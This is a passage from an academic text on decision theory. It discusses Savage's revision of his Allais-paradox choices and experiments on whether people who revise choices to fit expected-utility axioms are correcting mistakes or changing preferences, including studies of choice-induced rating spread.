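| Gamble 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Savage first chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, then Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, as many people do. No utilities for the three prizes fit both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of m and $2,500,000 a utility of w, then Gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 2 only if m is greater than 0.1w + 0.89m, which means that 0.11m is greater than 0.1w. Gamble 4 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 3 only if 0.1w is greater than 0.11m.

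Savage thought he now had to either give up part of his theory or change one of his choices. To decide, he pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

If a ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, Savage's choice of gamble makes no difference in either situation. If a ticket from 1 to 11 is drawn, the two situations are identical, and he is choosing between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the sure $500,000. He therefore kept his preference for Gamble 1 but switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

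He admitted that his first choices still attracted him, and that in one sense a preference cannot be mistaken because it is subjective. To show how a preference could be mistaken in another sense, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, because the new total of $2,228.41 hardly seems different. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

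### What Savage's reasoning shows

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct Savage's change of mind step by step in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. They use John Broome's account of reasoning, in which a person forms a new attitude that seems to her to follow from attitudes she already has. Savage at first preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He then found that he preferred Gamble 3 on the assumption that one of tickets 1 to 11 would come up, and that he was indifferent on the assumption that one of the others would. He inferred an overall preference for Gamble 3 from these two attitudes.

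He then had two contradictory preferences. Reasoning of this kind can add attitudes but not remove them, so Dietrich and his co-authors suggest that one of the two disappeared automatically. Savage had described a similar experience with circular preferences. When he compared them, he found that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

That phrase could mean either that Savage had never really preferred Gamble 4 and had been wrong about what he wanted, or that he had preferred it and his preference then changed.

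Dietrich and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes reason their way to obeying an axiom without starting from the belief that rationality requires it. But they deny that Savage corrected the kind of error that many behavioural economists have in mind when they try to recover people's true preferences from flawed choices. He had not misread the gambles, since Allais had stated every prize and probability. He had not made a slip like adding 11,866 to 14,977 and getting 26,853 instead of 26,843. Nor had he given in to a temptation against his better judgement.

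Savage had looked at the same gambles in two ways. When he thought about overall probabilities, he was comparing a 90 percent chance of getting nothing with an 89 percent chance, and the difference seemed trivial. When he thought about tickets 1 to 11, he was comparing a small risk of getting nothing with no risk. He trusted the second comparison, which is understandable because his theory describes every act by what it yields in each state.

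But the table of tickets is only one of many that fit Allais's description. Suppose Gamble 3 pays out on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 on tickets 12 to 21. By his own reasoning, Savage can then ignore only tickets 22 to 100, where both gambles pay nothing. He is left comparing an 11 in 21 chance of $500,000 with a 10 in 21 chance of $2,500,000, and even a cautious person might choose the larger prize.

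Savage would reply that the arrangement of the tickets cannot matter, because in his theory only each gamble's own prizes and probabilities count. Dietrich and his co-authors point out that Savage needed this assumption to treat his table as a fair picture of Allais's gambles. Someone who prefers Gamble 3 under one arrangement and Gamble 4 under the other therefore violates Savage's theory, but the theory does not determine which preference she should give up.

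### Arguments for and against the axiom

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether Savage's argument would persuade other people. They gave 29 participants Allais's two choices, and 59 percent chose as Savage first had. These participants then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr S. The rest, who had chosen the safer gamble both times, read a defence of the first group's choices by a Dr A. When allowed to reconsider, most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. Dietrich and his co-authors note that the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

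A second experiment by Slovic and Tversky gave participants both arguments before they chose. Participants rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as the axiom requires. This conflict makes it hard to treat either the ratings or the choices as people's considered view.

Other early studies were just as inconclusive. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed several principles of decision theory with business executives for about half an hour after they had made their choices. Most of their choices agreed with the principles either from the start or after the discussion, but critics worried that he might have unintentionally steered the executives. In 1974, Herbert Moskowitz used written arguments and real stakes, and found only a small shift towards the axiom.

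### Choosing a rule before breaking it

A person who changes her choice after hearing an expert's argument may be deferring to the expert. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reduced this problem by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow, and only then showing them any conflict between those rules and their choices. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

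In the first part, participants saw general rules, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six were the same axioms reversed. Reversed transitivity, for example, picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C.

In the second part, participants chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Many of the lotteries came from earlier studies in which people often violated the axioms. In the third part, whenever a participant's choices had broken a rule she had adopted, she saw the rule and the choices together. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both or do nothing. Any decision in the experiment could determine her pay, including the decision to adopt a rule.

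Participants adopted the standard axioms about 85 percent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 percent of the time. But people who had adopted an axiom were no better at obeying it. They violated it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had not adopted it, a difference that could be due to chance. The next table shows what participants did when they saw the conflict.

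| Rule | Number of violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| All reversed axioms | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

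Of these rules, branch independence is the closest to Savage's case. Under this rule, a part that two gambles share (like tickets 12 to 100) should not affect the choice between them. In just over half of the 22 violations, people changed their choices, as Savage did. No one simply dropped the rule. These shares are rough because there were so few violations.

When someone revises a choice to fit an axiom, Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the original choice as a mistake by her own standards. They are more cautious about choices that people left unrevised, and the results for the dominance axiom support this caution. Dominance requires someone to prefer one lottery to another if, for any given amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning more. It was the most popular of the six axioms, adopted by 90 percent of participants, yet 85 percent of those participants violated it at least once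 and then left half the conflicts unrevised. Hardly anyone wants a worse chance of winning money. These participants had probably not understood what was wrong, or were too tired to care, so their failure to revise is weak evidence that they stood by their choices.

### Pressure to be consistent

People may also revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. The reversed axioms help measure this effect, because participants saw them in the same format and with the same neutral wording as the real ones. When participants resolved a conflict by changing either the rule or their choices, they kept the rule 79 percent of the time if it was a real axiom and 36 percent of the time if it was a reversed one. A general willingness to follow rules therefore does not explain all the revisions.

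It may account for more of them in the case of independence, the general principle behind Savage's reversal. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 participants, with this axiom and its opposite as the only rules of interest. Participants adopted the axiom 75 percent of the time and its opposite 25 percent. But when they broke a rule they had adopted, they changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases, whichever rule it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier decisions online. Even so, the online revisions give no reason to think that people changed their choices because they saw the point of the axiom.

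The online participants also took a test of reflective thinking. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36 percent versus 17 percent). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27 and 30 percent). If revising towards the axiom were a sign of careful thought, one might expect the opposite, although people who reason less carefully may have more mistakes to correct.

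Experimenters can also reduce the pressure by never mentioning a rule or an inconsistency. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of their answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with expected utility theory, the average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761, which closed about a quarter of the gap. In two older studies, people's choices depended on whether the experimenters described the options in terms of lives saved or lives lost. When Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley asked people to write down their reasons before choosing, this effect disappeared, but in a later study by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates it only shrank.

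Thought without any prompting from an expert therefore does seem to bring choices closer to the theory, but it leaves many violations in place.

### Reconsidering choices about retirement

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes an experiment in which 596 Cornell students made 37 hypothetical choices about investments that would fix their yearly spending in retirement. The same choice appeared in several forms. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages, each with a 50 percent chance of going well, while another showed the resulting 25 percent chances directly. The experimenters pointed out inconsistencies between the students' choices but never stated an axiom.

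When a student had chosen differently in two forms of the same problem, the experimenters showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or the same. They also showed some pairs that the student had answered consistently, to find out how often people change their answers just because someone asks. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole procedure. The figures below are for this group and come from the 2021 revision, which was still a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

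Students revised 46 percent of their inconsistent pairs of choices so that the two agreed, but changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that were already consistent. Inconsistencies between the different forms fell from 22.4 percent of those possible at the start to 8.4 percent by the end of the second session. Circular preferences fell from 38.1 percent of those possible to 5.3 percent.

The comparison with consistent pairs shows that students would not change just any choice on request. They may still have felt pressure to be consistent, because that pressure would have given them no reason to change two choices that already agreed. Students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted in only about 1 percent of their explanations for revising, but people may not notice or admit such a motive.

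One kind of inconsistency did not become rarer. Students sometimes made a different choice for age 50 when it was part of a complete plan in which they had turned down a safe investment at 35. The rate was 13.9 percent at the beginning and 14.2 percent at the end. The students may have been comparing their later prospects with the safe income they had given up. Benjamin and colleagues tested a model based on this idea, which predicted that students would take more risks in the complete plan. About as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so the model does not explain most of the cases. These inconsistencies still persisted through repeated reconsideration, which makes them better candidates for real preferences than the ones that became rarer.

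### Mistakes or changed wants

For each revision, the students in the later sample also picked a reason from a list. Their answers are directly relevant to whether they had corrected an estimate or formed a new preference.

| Reason for revising | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| "I made a mistake when I first chose" | 45.7% |
| "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" | 38.4% |
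| Some of the options are equally good | 9.4% |

Benjamin and his co-authors count the first two answers as support for the axioms. They suggest that students who gave the second answer had come to understand their preferences better. But read literally, that answer means that the student's preference changed. The list had no option for students who thought they had discovered what they had wanted all along, so some of them may have picked the second answer for lack of a better one. The data are not enough to tell how many did.

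Students who kept an inconsistency said in 56.8 percent of cases that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and in 24.9 percent that some of the options were equally good. Those who gave the second reason had broken no axiom that matters to them, because someone who is indifferent between options may choose either.

A further check compares the two sessions. If students were only tidying up their answers, they could have made them consistent in a different direction each time. Their initial choices agreed across the two sessions 68.1 percent of the time and their final choices 72.2 percent, an increase that is statistically significant but small. It fits the idea that students were getting closer to preferences they already had. It also fits the idea that they acquired new preferences in the first session and either kept them or came to them again in the second.

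Like Railton's theory of a person's good, the procedure assumes that what people choose after more deliberation is a better guide to what matters for them. In the 2020 abstract, Benjamin and colleagues went further and claimed that the procedure could "disentangle preferences from mistakes". They dropped that phrase in the 2021 revision and claimed only that the procedure provides a better measure of the preferences that should guide advice and policy, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

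The study also shows how random errors can look like a change in taste. Students increasingly chose the riskier options during the experiment. Benjamin and his co-authors fitted a statistical model in which each choice reflects a student's attitude to risk plus a random error. In this model, the variance of the errors fell by about 70 percent, while the average attitude to risk showed no clear change.

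Suppose, for example, that a student prefers a risky investment but mistakenly chooses the alternative 30 percent of the time. If further thought reduces her error rate to 10 percent, she will pick the risky investment in 90 percent of her choices instead of 70 percent. Someone who only counted her choices would conclude that she had become more willing to take risks. The model avoids this conclusion because it attributes every violation of expected utility theory to error. An observer who looked only at choices would have to make a similar assumption.

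### When ratings spread after a choice

Random error has been an even bigger problem in a long series of psychological experiments on how choosing affects what people like. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household products such as toasters and desk lamps. He let each student choose one of two products as a gift and then had her rate them all again. The chosen product's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. The effect was larger when the two products' initial ratings were close.

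Brehm's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes or actions conflict. A student who gives up an attractive lamp to get a toaster will feel better about her choice if she comes to think less of the lamp. On this account, her choice has changed her preference, even though she has learned nothing new about the lamp.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Their argument assumes only that ratings contain some random error and that people tend to choose what they prefer.

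Suppose that, of the students who first rated the toaster and the lamp at 5 each, half really value the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4, and the other half value them the other way round. Their equal ratings were accidental. Suppose also that their second ratings are right on average. Across all these students, both products will still average 5 the second time. But Brehm's method groups the ratings by whether the student chose or rejected the product. If every student chooses the product she really prefers, the chosen products will average 6 the second time and the rejected ones 4.

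| Chance of choosing the preferred product | Second rating of chosen product | Second rating of rejected product | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The spread is larger when choices more accurately reflect what people already like. Choosing does not cause any of this spread, and the experimenter merely learns from each student's choice which way their first ratings were wrong.

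Chen and Risen's remedy is a control group that rates the products twice before choosing. The experimenter sorts this group's ratings by the choices the students make afterwards. If these students always choose what they prefer, their ratings will also spread by 2, even though they rated the products before choosing. If the ratings of the students who chose between the two rounds spread by 2.6, only the remaining 0.6 can be an effect of choosing. When Chen and Risen ran this control, ratings did spread before the choice.

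Later studies that avoid the artefact suggest that choosing also has a real effect. In 2021, Hagar Enisman and two colleagues combined 43 such studies, with about 2,200 participants, and found that choosing changed ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, which psychologists would call a small to medium effect. Brehm was therefore probably right that choices can alter ratings, although his own experiment could not show it.

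One control removes any link between the choice and what the person already likes. In a 2010 study, Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to read consciously, and asked them to pick one, but actually showed no names. The experimenters told the participants which destination they had supposedly picked, and the participants then rated it higher than before. Ratings did not rise in the same way when a computer made the choice.

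Since the choice could not reflect her preferences, Chen and Risen's argument does not apply. But her preference may still not have changed. She believed that she had picked the destination herself, so she may have reasoned that some part of her must like it. In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would. On that reading, she revised a belief about her tastes because of misleading evidence.

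### Valuations that change during a choice

Douglas Lee and Jean Daunizeau argued in 2020 that at least part of the change in ratings happens while people are still comparing the options, before the choice that is supposed to trigger dissonance. A first rating is often a quick impression. When someone has to choose between two snacks that she rated equally, she thinks about them more closely and perhaps notices that one is saltier than she remembered. She adjusts both values until she is confident enough to choose, and her second rating reflects those adjustments.

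To test why people's ratings of food items change when they choose between them, researchers asked people how certain they were of their ratings and how confident they were in their choices. If the change relieves discomfort, it should be largest when people doubt their choice. If it is part of making the decision, larger changes should go with greater confidence, and ratings should move most when people were initially unsure of them. The results favoured the second explanation.

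Noisy ratings of fixed preferences would also produce much the same pattern. People's least certain ratings are likely to contain the largest errors, and so to change most the second time. Someone who likes one snack much better than the other will choose it confidently, and her second ratings will move apart even if her first ones happened to match. These results therefore support Lee and Daunizeau's account only to the extent that the changes are larger than in a group that rates everything twice before choosing.

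Alexia Gaudeul and Paolo Crosetto gave participants 20 seconds to make a choice, which they could revise as often as they liked. At first, participants were drawn to an option when the experimenters added another that was clearly worse than it, which is a well-known effect. By the end of the 20 seconds, this effect had disappeared. Thinking seems to have removed a distortion, since the worse option gave participants no reason to favour the better one over the rest.

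### Testing for a better estimate

Researchers can separate the effect of choosing from random error by including a control group that rates the items twice without choosing in between. Similarly, they can test whether thinking changes ratings on average by asking some people to think about an item between two ratings and giving others an unrelated task. Neither comparison shows whether ratings changed because people estimated their existing tastes better or because they acquired new ones.

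We need something to check the ratings against. Suppose people rate an unfamiliar snack at 5 on average. We randomly assign half of them to think about it for ten minutes, and they then rate it at 7. Then everyone eats the snack and reports how much they enjoyed it.

| Effect of thinking | Enjoyment of those who thought | Enjoyment of those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| It improved the estimate | 7 | 7 |
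| It changed the taste | 7 | 5 |
| It made the estimate worse | 5 | 5 |

The experiment needs to include people who did not think. In both of the first two rows, the second rating of 7 matches the enjoyment of those who thought, so a design that followed only them could not distinguish a correct forecast from a self-fulfilling one.

The possibility in the last row is serious. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported that students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it some weeks later than students who had not. Analysing their reasons may have drawn the first group towards posters whose merits were easy to state but which they liked less in the long run. Further thought had changed their valuations for the worse, judged by their own later satisfaction.

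Researchers could apply this kind of test to some larger decisions. They could ask a random half of the people with offers abroad to picture the year in detail, and then compare how lonely the people who went were in each group. They would have to account for the possibility that picturing the year affected who went. The results would also only be averages, so the woman could not use them to find out which row described her own evening. The donor's case offers nothing comparable to measure, because he will never visit the forest and does not value its survival for his own enjoyment.
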